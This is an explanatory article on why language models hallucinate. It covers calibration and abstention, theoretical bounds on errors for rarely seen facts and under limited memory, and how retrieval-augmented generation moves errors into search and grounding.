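# External knowledge stores and calibrated uncertainty as remedies for hallucination in language models

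## Hallucination and the two proposed remedies

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models, which underlie ChatGPT and similar chatbots, are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. When a physician asked ChatGPT for a reference, it cited a convincing journal article that did not exist. In another incident, lawyers were sanctioned for citing six nonexistent court cases. Lenat and Marcus (2023) report both incidents in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*.

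One common remedy for hallucination is to keep facts in a store outside the model, where people can read and correct them. Another is to have the model estimate how likely it is to be right, so that it can decline to answer when that likelihood is low. But the store can contain errors and the estimates can be wrong, so it is unclear whether either remedy removes hallucination or only moves it to another part of the system.

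OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's co-authors, gave three different dates, all wrong. Now suppose someone asks a model for the birthday of a person with less written about them than Kalai, such as a retired church organist whose date of birth, 12 March, appears online only on one page of a parish website.

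### Two ways to get a birthday wrong

The model may answer "4 June". That contradicts the world, and it is what most people mean by hallucination.

The user may instead paste in the parish page and ask for a summary, and the summary may give her birthday as 21 March. The page contains the correct date, so the summary contradicts its source. This is a failure of grounding. A statement is grounded when the source it is based on supports it.

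Whether a statement is true is separate from whether its source supports it. If the parish secretary mistyped 12 March as 12 May, a summary that repeats 12 May is grounded but false, while one that gives 12 March is true but has no support on the page. OpenAI defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, which leaves out the second case. That case matters for any system that gives documents to a model, because a reader who checks the answer against the document will find that they disagree and cannot tell which to believe.

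### How a model arrives at a date

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one (usually one of the likelier ones), appends it, and runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of those steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

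Pretraining, the first large stage of training, adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, so that passages from the training text score high on this formula. Facts get into the weights as a by-product. Yadav, Schindler and colleagues write in *External Knowledge Integration in Large Language Models* that, unlike a database, the weights hold knowledge only implicitly, keep it as it was at the time of training, and yield a particular fact through probabilistic generation instead of a fixed query. The facts that a model can produce from its weights alone are its parametric knowledge. A model that answers with no store or search tool to consult is working closed-book.

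Mozart's birthday, 27 January, appears many times in the training text, so a model answering closed-book assigns high probability to that date after the words "Mozart's birthday is". After the same words about the organist, the model still assigns high probability to the answer being a date, because dates follow such words, but it may spread that probability thinly over much of the calendar. It then picks one date, and a pure guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

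Nothing in this loop checks whether a date came from a remembered passage or from the general shape of biographies, and both come out in the same confident sentence. Pretraining does not teach the difference either. As OpenAI points out, it attaches no true or false labels to statements and shows the model only examples of fluent language. (Why this makes some errors unavoidable for rare facts is a matter of statistics.)

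The spread of the probabilities carries some information, and several methods for estimating confidence start from it. But a token's probability is the probability of a wording, not a fact. "12 March" and "March 12" split the probability of the same date, and an error that many websites repeat can get a very high probability.

### What a store and a confidence estimate promise

A knowledge store is a collection of facts or documents, kept outside a model's weights, that people and programs can read, correct and search. In the most common arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches the store for relevant text and gives it to the model with the question. For the question about the organist, the system would retrieve the parish page.

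Storing a fact, such as a date, on a page outside the model is meant to offer three advantages. Anyone can read the page and check the date. If the date is wrong, whoever maintains the page can correct it in a minute, whereas the model's weights contain no single line to edit, and changing one fact in them is the subject of a research field called knowledge editing. The model's answer can also link to the page so that readers can check the source. These advantages depend on the search finding the page and the model following it, and either step can fail.

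A confidence estimate adds no facts. It promises only that the system will decline when it is likely to be wrong. Confidence here means a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and abstention means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". A system is calibrated when its confidence agrees with how often it is right:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every value of c it reports

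Suppose a model is asked 20 birthday questions. On ten of them, about famous people, it gives a confidence of 0.9, and nine of its answers are correct. On the other ten, about people like the organist, it gives a confidence of 0.2, and two are correct. This model is calibrated. If it answers every question, it gives nine wrong dates. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 0.5, it gives one wrong date and says "I don't know" ten times.

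Answering only above a confidence threshold is called selective prediction. Here it lowers coverage, the share of questions answered, from 100% to 50%, and selective risk, the error rate among the answers given, from 45% to 10%. But it also causes two over-refusals, questions on which the model abstained although it would have answered correctly.

Calibration alone would not have achieved this. A model that reported 0.55 on all 20 questions would also be calibrated, since 11 of the 20 answers are correct, but its confidence scores would lack discrimination, the ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, so no threshold could separate the two.

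### Who asked for what

Writing knowledge down explicitly is much older than language models. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they spot bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program did not include anything the doctors could not put into words. Neural networks, which learn from examples, later displaced this approach.

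In *The Next Decade in AI*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2020) argued for bringing part of it back, in hybrid systems that combine learning with explicit knowledge, reasoning, and internal models of the world that the system updates as events unfold. His evidence came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When told that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, and asked where the clothes were, GPT-2 continued with "at my mom's house". When given a problem in which two of six frogs on a log leave and three others join, it answered seventeen. Marcus noticed that each answer was of the right type, a place or a number, but wrong in the detail, as the organist's made-up birthday was.

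GPT-2 is long obsolete, and its errors are little evidence about current systems. Marcus also proposed a research direction rather than a finished design, so it is hard to say whether anyone has built what he proposed. RAG stores knowledge outside the weights, but retrieved text falls well short of the structured, self-updating model of the world that he had in mind.

Three years later Marcus could point to a concrete system, Cyc, on which Doug Lenat had spent his career. Cyc is a base of commonsense knowledge written in a formal logical language, and it took a team of logicians and programmers four decades and about 2,000 person-years to build. It derives answers by chaining facts and rules, uses over 1,100 specialised reasoning modules to keep it fast, and can print every step with the source of every fact. Lenat and Marcus complained that language models learn to be plausible and not necessarily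 correct, and they listed 16 things that a trustworthy AI should be able to do. The list includes both remedies, since it says the system should have access to the provenance of each fact it uses and a realistic picture of what it does and doesn't know, so that it doesn't present wild guesses as confidently as well-supported claims.

They saw five ways to join Cyc to a language model. Cyc could flag the model's false statements, generate millions of true commonsense sentences for the model to train on, draw new conclusions from the model's output, or supply the audit trail that the model lacks. The model could also translate English into Cyc's language to help fill its knowledge store. A small trial shows how well this translation worked in 2023. GPT-3 was asked to translate a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. Its translation looked right at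 first glance, but it mistakenly made the date, rather than "you", the thing that touched the object.

Cyc existed and had users, but Lenat and Marcus present pairing it with a language model only as a set of opportunities. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), a reply to their paper, objects that Cyc is proprietary and complex and that its reception outside Lenat's company, Cycorp, was lukewarm. Cyc's strength is common sense, such as the fact that people believe cats can breathe. An organist's birthday would have to come from another database that the system consults.

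Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, proposed a similar separation. *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, by Bengio and Hu, argues that the weak point of language models is that one network has to both hold a model of the world and carry out inference, the work of getting from that knowledge to an answer. These jobs call for networks of different sizes. Go has a handful of rules, so a good model of it is tiny, but playing at champion level takes a very large network. A large network that learns the rules and the play together from limited data can end up with a needlessly complicated picture of the rules. Bengio and Hu would keep the world model compact and train a large inference network on as many questions as the available computing power allows.

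Their world model might itself be a neural network that scores how well an answer fits a question, rather than a store whose pages anyone can open and correct. They add that a system relying on a single world model can be confidently wrong, because limited data usually fit several different ones. Bengio's laboratory had built one part of the proposal, GFlowNets, a method for sampling varied candidate solutions in proportion to a score, with uses in drug discovery and in inferring causal graphs. Separating the two halves of a language model remained a long-term goal.

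That goal became "Scientist AI", which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, put forward mainly as protection against AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Hallucination is a side issue for them, but the design bears directly on it. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, each with a probability. An inference machine then takes a question x and a candidate answer y and returns the probability of y, averaged over the theories h given the data D:

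P(y | x, D) = Σₕ P(h | D) · P(y | x, h)

Suppose the parish page had given the organist's birthday as "12/3". The secretary might put the day first (with probability 0.7, say) or the month first (0.2), or the page might be about a namesake (0.1). Averaging over these three theories, weighted by their probabilities, gives 12 March a probability of about 0.7 and 3 December about 0.2. A system that used only the most probable theory would state 12 March as certain.

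Bengio and colleagues also point out that a language model can be perfectly calibrated about what people would write and still be a poor guide to what is true, since people lie and make mistakes. Their system is supposed to treat the truth of a claim as a hidden cause, and the fact that somebody made the claim as evidence about whether it is true.

The follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), turns this into a rule for preparing training data, called contextualization. The parish page would enter the data as "the parish website stated, on such a date, that her birthday is 12 March", and the birthday itself would stay an unknown with a probability attached. The paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. The system it describes can also withhold an answer, but the trigger differs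 from that of abstention as defined above. It withholds a prediction when releasing it would raise the estimated risk of some specified harm by too much, so it would still give an uncertain but harmless birthday, with a low probability.

Nobody has yet shown a working Scientist AI. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build one, and it plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional book excerpt. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero needs to train and test the core components at scale.

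### The case against a new architecture

Many researchers doubt that language models need either remedy. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation have done better than methods that build in human knowledge. On that view, hallucination should fade as models grow. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, are closed domains, while common sense is open-ended. Bengio and Hu doubted that scale would make models reliable and pointed to tasks on which larger models did worse, though those models are now several generations old.

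OpenAI disagrees with both Sutton's camp and the architects. It argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever a model's size or search tools, because some questions have no answer that anyone can determine. It also argues that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, which does not require a larger model. A small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with some ability has to estimate how reliable its answer is. In OpenAI's view, the obstacle is that most tests give full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know", so it proposes changing the scoring.

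There is some evidence that language models can give far fewer wrong answers without a gain in accuracy. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 75% of questions wrongly. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered only 26% wrongly because it abstained far more often, and its share of correct answers was slightly lower.

So OpenAI accepts the second remedy and disputes only that it requires a new kind of system. Bengio would object that a model trained on human text and human approval learns what people will say and accept, and that its confidence may track that instead of the truth. Better scoring can get a model to say "I don't know" about the organist's birthday, but a user who wants the date still needs the parish page.

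## Why a model that relies on its weights alone asserts falsehoods

A model that relies on its weights alone can get a parish organist's birthday wrong for two reasons. The parish page that gives the date may not have been in its training text, or the page was there but the weights did not retain the date. Three mathematical results from 2026 cover these cases. They concern idealised models and random facts, so they set limits but don't predict how often a particular chatbot will err. They do show fairly precisely what a knowledge store could fix, and how far a model without one can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer.

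### Writing valid text and recognising it

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare writing a valid answer with deciding whether a given answer is valid. They prove that a pretrained model that is bad at deciding whether answers are valid must also be bad at writing valid ones.

The proof begins with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts V and errors E. For a question about the organist, V contains "12 March" and "I don't know", and E contains the other 364 dates. The proof assumes that the training text follows a distribution p with no errors, which favours the model because real training text has many. The model learns its own distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text from E.

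Now imagine a judge who sees one text at a time and has to accept or reject it. Half of the texts come from p and are valid. The other half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can act as this judge if it accepts a text whenever its own probability for that text is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Call the share of texts that it misjudges err_iiv, for "Is-It-Valid", the paper's name for the task. Theorem 1 then reads:

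err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model assigns to the texts above the threshold and the total that the training distribution assigns to them.

The factor of 2 comes from the judge's two kinds of mistake. If the judge accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judge's test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so its share of the generated texts is at least twice its share of the test. When the judge rejects valid texts that together make up a share m of the training text, they make up m/2 of the test. The total probability of texts below the threshold must be the same for the model as for the training text, to within δ. Each valid text below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and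 the rest must go to errors.

A small example shows how tight this bound is. If the parish page was missing from the training text and the model has learned only that birthdays are dates, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. (This leaves out "I don't know" for the moment.) Since 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, the judge rejects every date, including 12 March, and gets half of its test wrong. No date's probability is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

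The theorem covers errors of every kind and connects them to what statisticians already know about classification. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model learns to recognise bad spelling and rarely produces any. Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, predicts each word from the previous two. It cannot determine whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", and Kalai and colleagues show that it must get at least half of such sentences wrong. OpenAI gives a newer example, in which the chatbot model DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Better models can fix errors like these, but birthdays are different because no pattern connects a name to a date.

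### Facts that appear only once

For such facts Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific bound, their Theorem 3. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a fixed set and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The training text holds N examples, some of which may be abstentions. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method at all then produces a model with

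err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The proof uses the people mentioned once to estimate how many people the text has missed altogether, rather than showing that the model gets the once-mentioned birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings so far are of species she has seen only once, then about a fifth of her next sightings will be of species new to her.

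If a training text contains a billion birthday statements, 200 million of them may concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. In that case, if new birthday questions come up with the same frequencies as in the text, about 20% of them will concern people whose birthdays the text never gives. The model can only guess these birthdays, and it is wrong 364 times out of 365. With N at one billion and δ at zero, the correction terms subtract about one percentage point, and the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18.9%. With only a million statements, the corrections are much larger and the minimum drops to about 8%, so it is close to 20% only for very large collections.

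The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* explains why the bound holds for every training method. What a model learns cannot depend on the birthdays of people who are absent from its training text. We can therefore treat those birthdays as if they were picked at random after training, in which case no judge does better on them than a coin toss. The supplement also describes a method that nearly attains the bound. It memorises every answer in the training text, even those that appear once, and picks a random date for everyone else. It would answer correctly about the organist if the parish page was in the text, but it would still hallucinate nearly 20% of the time.

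That method also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text does not help much. For each type of question, a calibrated model outputs "I don't know" as often as the training text does. If the text gives that answer to one birthday question in twenty, so does the model, whether or not the date was in its training text.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version of the singleton bound, without prompts or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination. Country capitals appear so often that sr is near zero, which is consistent with how rarely models get them wrong. But the bound does little to explain some well-known failures. Books and journal articles also tend to appear many times, in reference lists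 and on their authors' websites, yet invented references like the one ChatGPT gave the physician have been a prominent problem. Kalai and colleagues suspect that these errors come from the models themselves, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

### Two meanings of calibration

Both bounds contain δ, and a model with a large enough δ is not constrained by them. For example, a model that answers every birthday question with "I don't know" never makes an error. In the simple case where the training text always gives a date, this model puts all its probability on a phrase that the text never uses. Its δ is therefore 1, so the bound falls below zero and is consistent with any error rate.

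Pretraining pushes models away from this escape because it raises the probability of the training text. If the model gave too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling those probabilities up by a small factor, and the others down to compensate, would raise the probability of the training text further. A fully trained model should have no such easy gain left, so its δ should be close to zero. Later training can change this. OpenAI reproduces a measurement in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

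These theorems concern the calibration of the probabilities a model assigns to texts, whereas the second remedy needs the model's stated confidence to be calibrated. A model can have either kind of calibration without the other. The model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a δ of zero, but if it picks 4 June and reports that it is 99% sure, its stated confidence is far too high. The correct figure is 1/365. The model that always declines has the worst possible δ but states no false confidence.

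The title of the 2024 paper concerns models that imitate text faithfully, and a model that declines to answer when it should no longer does that. The title is therefore no argument against training models to report how sure they are. But good stated confidence doesn't prevent hallucination by itself. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, attach a confidence of 0% to each answer, and have a calibration error of zero. The model must also abstain when its confidence is low, which is why their paper proposes tests that state the penalty for a wrong answer.

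### Recognising what one knows takes memory

If missing facts were the only cause of false assertions, a model could in principle avoid them by answering only questions about facts it saw in training. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, ask what this would require. They make the problem easier by assuming a closed world, in which the training text contains every fact that matters and any other claim counts as false. The model then only has to distinguish the claims it has seen from all others, a task computer scientists call membership testing.

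The classic tool for it is the Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970. A filter keeps a compact trace of a set instead of the set itself. It accepts every member, but it also accepts a share ε of non-members, because their traces happen to coincide with those of members. In a simplified version, the filter keeps a code of b random-looking bits for each fact, and a false claim matches by chance with a probability of 1/2ᵇ. A false-positive rate of ε therefore costs

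log₂(1/ε) bits per fact

and when facts are rare among plausible claims, no filter that accepts all the facts can manage with less. A rate of 1% costs 6.6 bits per fact, and a rate of 0.01% costs 13.3 bits. If someone puts 10,000 made-up birthdays to these two filters, the cheaper one accepts about 100 of them and the other about one. Each halving of the rate takes one more bit for every stored fact, and a rate of exactly zero would take unlimited memory as the number of plausible claims grows.

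Guo and Li extend this from yes-or-no filters to testers that return a confidence between 0 and 1. Let μ_K be the distribution of confidence scores on facts and μ_N the distribution on non-facts. The memory needed for n facts is about

n · KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) bits, where KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence measures how different two distributions are. For the Bloom filter, the score on a fact is always 1, and the score on a non-fact is 1 with probability ε, so the sum has a single term, 1 · log₂(1/ε), which is again the filter's memory requirement. However a model separates its scores on true claims from its scores on false ones, a larger difference requires more memory.

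Guo and Li prove that giving middling confidence to half-forgotten facts is a bad use of limited memory if the penalty is log-loss, the usual one in training. Log-loss is −ln x for a confidence of x in a fact and −ln(1 − x) for the same confidence in a non-fact. Suppose a model has three bits of memory per fact. It can use them to give every fact a confidence of 0.9, but one non-fact in eight will then get 0.9 too, while the rest get zero. The average penalty is 0.11 on facts and 0.29 on non-facts. If the model instead stores half of the facts with six bits each, it can't distinguish the other half from non-facts, so it has to give both the same confidence. If that confidence is 0.23, the average penalty on non-facts is again 0.29, but the average penalty on facts is now 0.79.

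The best strategy always has the same form as the first one. It assigns the same high confidence to every fact and to a share q of the non-facts, and zero to all other non-facts. The share depends only on memory and equals 1/2ᵇ with b bits per fact. Allowing such a model to abstain does not help, because it has no discrimination, in the previous section's sense, between facts and the non-facts it wrongly accepts. Both get the same score, so any threshold that accepts the facts also accepts these non-facts.

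This conclusion depends on log-loss, which penalizes forgetting severely. A designer who minds hallucination more than over-refusal can use the same memory to store only half of the facts, at 13.3 bits each instead of 6.6. This lowers the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01%, but the system then refuses nearly all questions about the other half. Guo and Li's bound for yes-or-no decisions allows such trade-offs and rules out only a false-positive rate of zero, unless the system rejects everything. Hallucination about known facts can therefore become rare in a model without a store, but this requires more memory or more refusals.

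Researchers tested the predicted distribution of scores by training small two-layer transformers, with between about 8,800 and 33,000 weights, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As the theory predicts, some other strings received scores that overlapped with the high scores of the memorised strings, instead of scores near zero. The learned score distributions used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum. When the researchers put more emphasis on recognising the true strings, the networks also accepted more false ones.

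In another experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with two billion weights, on 10,000 facts. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The facts were random 13-digit numbers in some runs and real ISBNs, which identify books, in others. All twelve runs came within 14–22% of the minimum. Pretraining made the model learn faster but did not let it store more for the same error. These results fit the theory well, but the task was to score a string as known or unknown, which differs from writing an answer about a person.

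Guo and Li argue that training uses a model's capacity first on grammar and other regularities, which help with every sentence, and that only the remaining capacity goes to rare facts. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with invented biographies, in which a model with about 253 million weights reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in training. A model with 7.2 million weights got almost all of them wrong, though its sentences were perfectly grammatical. These results support the argument for small models, but Guo and Li do not measure how much room the largest commercial models have left for rare facts, so it is unclear whether memory is scarce in models with hundreds of billions of weights.

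### Facts that a model has seen and lost

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, a preprint, put missing facts and poorly stored facts into one formula. There are N possible questions, each with one of K answers assigned at random. The model sees the answers to M of them, keeps at most B bits about what it saw, and must answer every question without looking anything up. Its error rate is then at least

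(M/N) · D(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K)

The second part covers the questions it never saw, where it guesses among K answers. The first part covers the questions it did see. D(r) is the lowest error rate that any code can achieve with r bits per fact, a quantity known from the theory of data compression. It is the error rate D that solves

r = log₂K − h(D) − D · log₂(K − 1), with h(D) = −D · log₂D − (1 − D) · log₂(1 − D)

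and it reaches zero once r is at least log₂K.

Suppose a model has 160 bits of memory for answering 5,000 questions, each with ten possible answers. Storing one answer exactly takes log₂10, or 3.32 bits, so the memory has room for 48. If the model is trained on 50 answers, it has 3.2 bits for each and gets about 1% of them wrong. If it is trained on 500 and spreads the same memory over all of them, it has 0.32 bits for each and gets 65% of them wrong. The error rate over all 5,000 questions still falls, from 89.1% to 87.5%, because a little information about each of 500 answers prevents more errors than nearly complete information about 50. More training data therefore need not raise the overall error rate, but as the data grows, a fact's presence in it becomes weaker evidence that the model can recall that fact.

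A model that can abstain could store 48 answers exactly, answer those 48 questions and decline the other 4,952. It would make no errors, with a coverage of about 1%. But the formula assumes that the model already has a list of which questions it has seen, and doesn't count the memory this list needs. Wang and colleagues give the size of such a list as log₂ of the number of ways to choose M questions from N. For 48 out of 5,000, that is about 387 bits, more than twice the memory the answers take up. Guo and Li's result concerns the same memory requirement, since keeping track of which facts a model knows can take more memory than storing the facts.

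To look for these effects in real models, Wang and colleagues taught invented facts to several open models. Each fact linked a random name to a digit from 0 to 9, so guessing gives an error rate of 90%. They used LoRA adapters of different ranks, where a higher rank means more trainable weights. For Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, the error rates on facts it had been through ten times in training were these:

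| Adapter rank | 512 facts | 2,048 facts | 8,192 facts | 28,672 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2% | 11.8% | 70.4% | 88.4% |
| 16 | 3.2% | 4.7% | 38.2% | 86.2% |
| 64 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 10.5% | 71.2% |

Larger models showed the same pattern. A 32-billion-weight model based on DeepSeek-R1 got 33% of 8,192 taught facts wrong when the question resembled the training sentences, and 57% when it was a paraphrase. On names that it had not been trained on, its error rate stayed near 90%. The error rate on 8,192 questions was much lower when ten questions depended on one underlying fact (9%) than when each question had an unrelated answer (45%).

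The pattern fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that the adapters ran out of capacity. The digits for 8,192 facts amount to only about 27,000 bits, and even a small adapter on a model of this size has millions of trainable weights. Storing which name goes with which digit takes more bits, but much of the failure may still come from how training used the adapter rather than from a hard limit on what it could hold. Wang and colleagues warn that rank is only a stand-in for B and that the training procedure affects how much a model can store. Their models also had no option to decline, so the experiment measures lost facts but doesn't show what a model would do if it could say that it had lost them.

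### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues its title claim from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. In an argument of this kind, one can list all possible models, then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong.

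The argument's logic is hard to fault, but it supports less than the word "inevitable" suggests. It constructs a set of correct answers that every model fails to match at some point, but this gives little indication of how often a model fails on questions that people ask. It also guarantees only that each model will at some point give something other than the correct answer, which could be "I don't know" rather than a falsehood.

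OpenAI argues that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. Its counterexample to the claim that every possible system hallucinates is a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator. This system answers questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and outputs "I don't know" for anything it cannot answer.

But the example is a knowledge store with a perfect rule for abstaining. It keeps its facts exactly and can check whether a question is on its list. Guo and Li and Wang and colleagues show that both abilities take up much of the limited memory in a model's weights. OpenAI itself cites work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues on a related trade-off. In the settings they study, a model that generalises beyond its training text either produces some invalid statements or fails to produce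 the full range of valid ones. A model can thus always stop hallucinating if it answers few enough questions. But according to these results, a model with limited memory can't use its weights alone to answer everything it has ever seen and decline everything else without a mistake.

### What a store changes

The results rest on different assumptions, and a knowledge store removes only some of them.

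| Result | What it assumes | What a store changes |
|---|---|---|
| Validity bound (Kalai and colleagues) | Error-free training text, a small δ, and far more possible errors than valid answers | The bound still applies, but validity is easier to judge with the right page at hand |
| Singleton bound (Kalai and colleagues) | The same, and random answers that nobody can infer from other facts | The answer is no longer a guess if the search finds the page |
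| Membership bound (Guo and Li) | Random facts, rare among plausible claims, and limited memory | The weights no longer have to hold the facts |
| Coverage and compression (Wang and colleagues) | Random answers, limited memory, no looking up and no declining | Both parts of the error shrink for questions that the store covers |
| Computability argument | The model is a program, and the correct answers can be anything | Nothing, since a program with a store is still a program |

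An external store helps most with the memory limits. A disk can hold the parish page word for word, and adding another page leaves the first unchanged. Guo and Li therefore expect retrieval to work because memory in the weights is no longer the bottleneck. Wang and colleagues agree, but add that the bottleneck moves to finding the right text and verifying it.

They also ran a rough test in which the facts were in the prompt and the model only had to pick out the right one. They listed many facts and asked about one near the middle, wording the question differently from the fact. Errors rose as the list grew longer. They offer this as an analogy to their theorem, not as a test of it, but it suggests that a model can still fail to find a fact that is in its prompt.

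An external store can't help with questions that none of its pages answer. If the parish never recorded the organist's birthday, a system with a search tool must still guess or abstain. OpenAI states that its analysis also applies to models with search and retrieval, so such a system will keep guessing if its training has taught it only to imitate text.

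## Adding retrieval to a finished model

RAG gives a finished language model a knowledge store without changing the model's weights. It works very well for short factual questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. That is close to the highest score achievable, since the test has an estimated error rate of about 3%. But when they asked leading models for longer answers with sources, the best model still had a hallucination rate of about 30% with web search. The difference comes from errors in retrieving information from the store and using it in the answer.

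### From a document to an answer

A RAG system prepares its store before anyone asks a question. It splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long, and computes an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. These lists make up the index that the system later searches.

The fact may be missing from the store. Yadav and colleagues point out that in scientific fields, critical details are often in confidential datasheets, experimental records and internal reports, so a store built from public documents lacks them. Splitting documents into passages can also separate the parts of a fact. If the parish page has the organist's name in its heading and her birthday three paragraphs further down, the passage with her birthday may not include her name, and a search for her name may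 miss it.

When a question arrives, the system turns it into a query. It may first have a model rewrite the question, so that "When was she born?" becomes a query with the organist's name in it. It then computes an embedding q for the query and compares it with the embedding d of every passage, usually by cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ · ‖d‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The system ranks the passages by this score and keeps the top few. The typical error here is finding the wrong passage. A long article about the organist in the next village may match the query better than the parish page, because the score measures how close the topics are and not whether the passage contains the answer.

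The system then places the top passages in the prompt with the question and an instruction. A typical instruction, from *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), is "Use the following pieces of retrieved context to answer the question." The passages then influence the probability of each token in the model's answer.

A model can misread the right passage even when it is in the prompt. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 46.7% of Wu and colleagues' questions correctly from memory and 94.1% when it had a passage with the answer. Even with the passage, it answered only 86.3% of the questions about drug doses correctly. When the researchers added four more passages on similar topics, GPT-4o's overall score fell to 92.2%, while the score of Claude Opus, an Anthropic model of the same period, fell from 93.9% to 84.3%. Retrieving more passages raises the chance that the prompt includes the right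 one, but the extra passages can make the model less likely to use it.

The last stage attaches citations. In many systems the model generates these along with the rest of its answer, so a citation can point to a real page that doesn't contain the claim.

Losses at each stage compound. If the store contains the answer to 95% of questions, the search finds the right passage for 90% of those, and the model reads 94% of those passages correctly, the system answers about 80% of questions correctly from its store (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.94). On the other 20%, the model may abstain, guess from memory or repeat something from an irrelevant passage.

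Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced RAG under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and they treated the choice of passage as a matter of probability. For a question x and an answer y, one version of their model computes

P(y | x) ≈ Σ_z P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the top-ranked passages z. P(z | x) is the weight that the search gives to a passage, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that the model writes the answer after reading that passage. Suppose the search gives the parish page a weight of 0.8 and a page about a namesake 0.2. If the model writes "12 March" with a probability of 0.95 after reading the parish page and 0.01 after reading the other, the total is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.76.

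This looks like the formula Bengio's Scientist AI uses to average over theories, but the weights mean different things. Bengio's weights are probabilities that a theory is true, whereas P(z | x) reflects only how well a passage matches the question. If the parish secretary typed 12 May, the formula gives 12 May a high probability, whether or not that date is correct. Many current systems also skip the sum and put all the passages into one prompt, leaving the model to select which ones to use.

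### Searching more than once

A basic RAG system looks things up once. In a web-search agent, the model writes a query, reads the results, and decides whether to answer, open a page or search again. A first search for the organist's birthday might find only a newspaper notice of her retirement, which names the parish. A second search with the parish's name could then find the page with her birthday.

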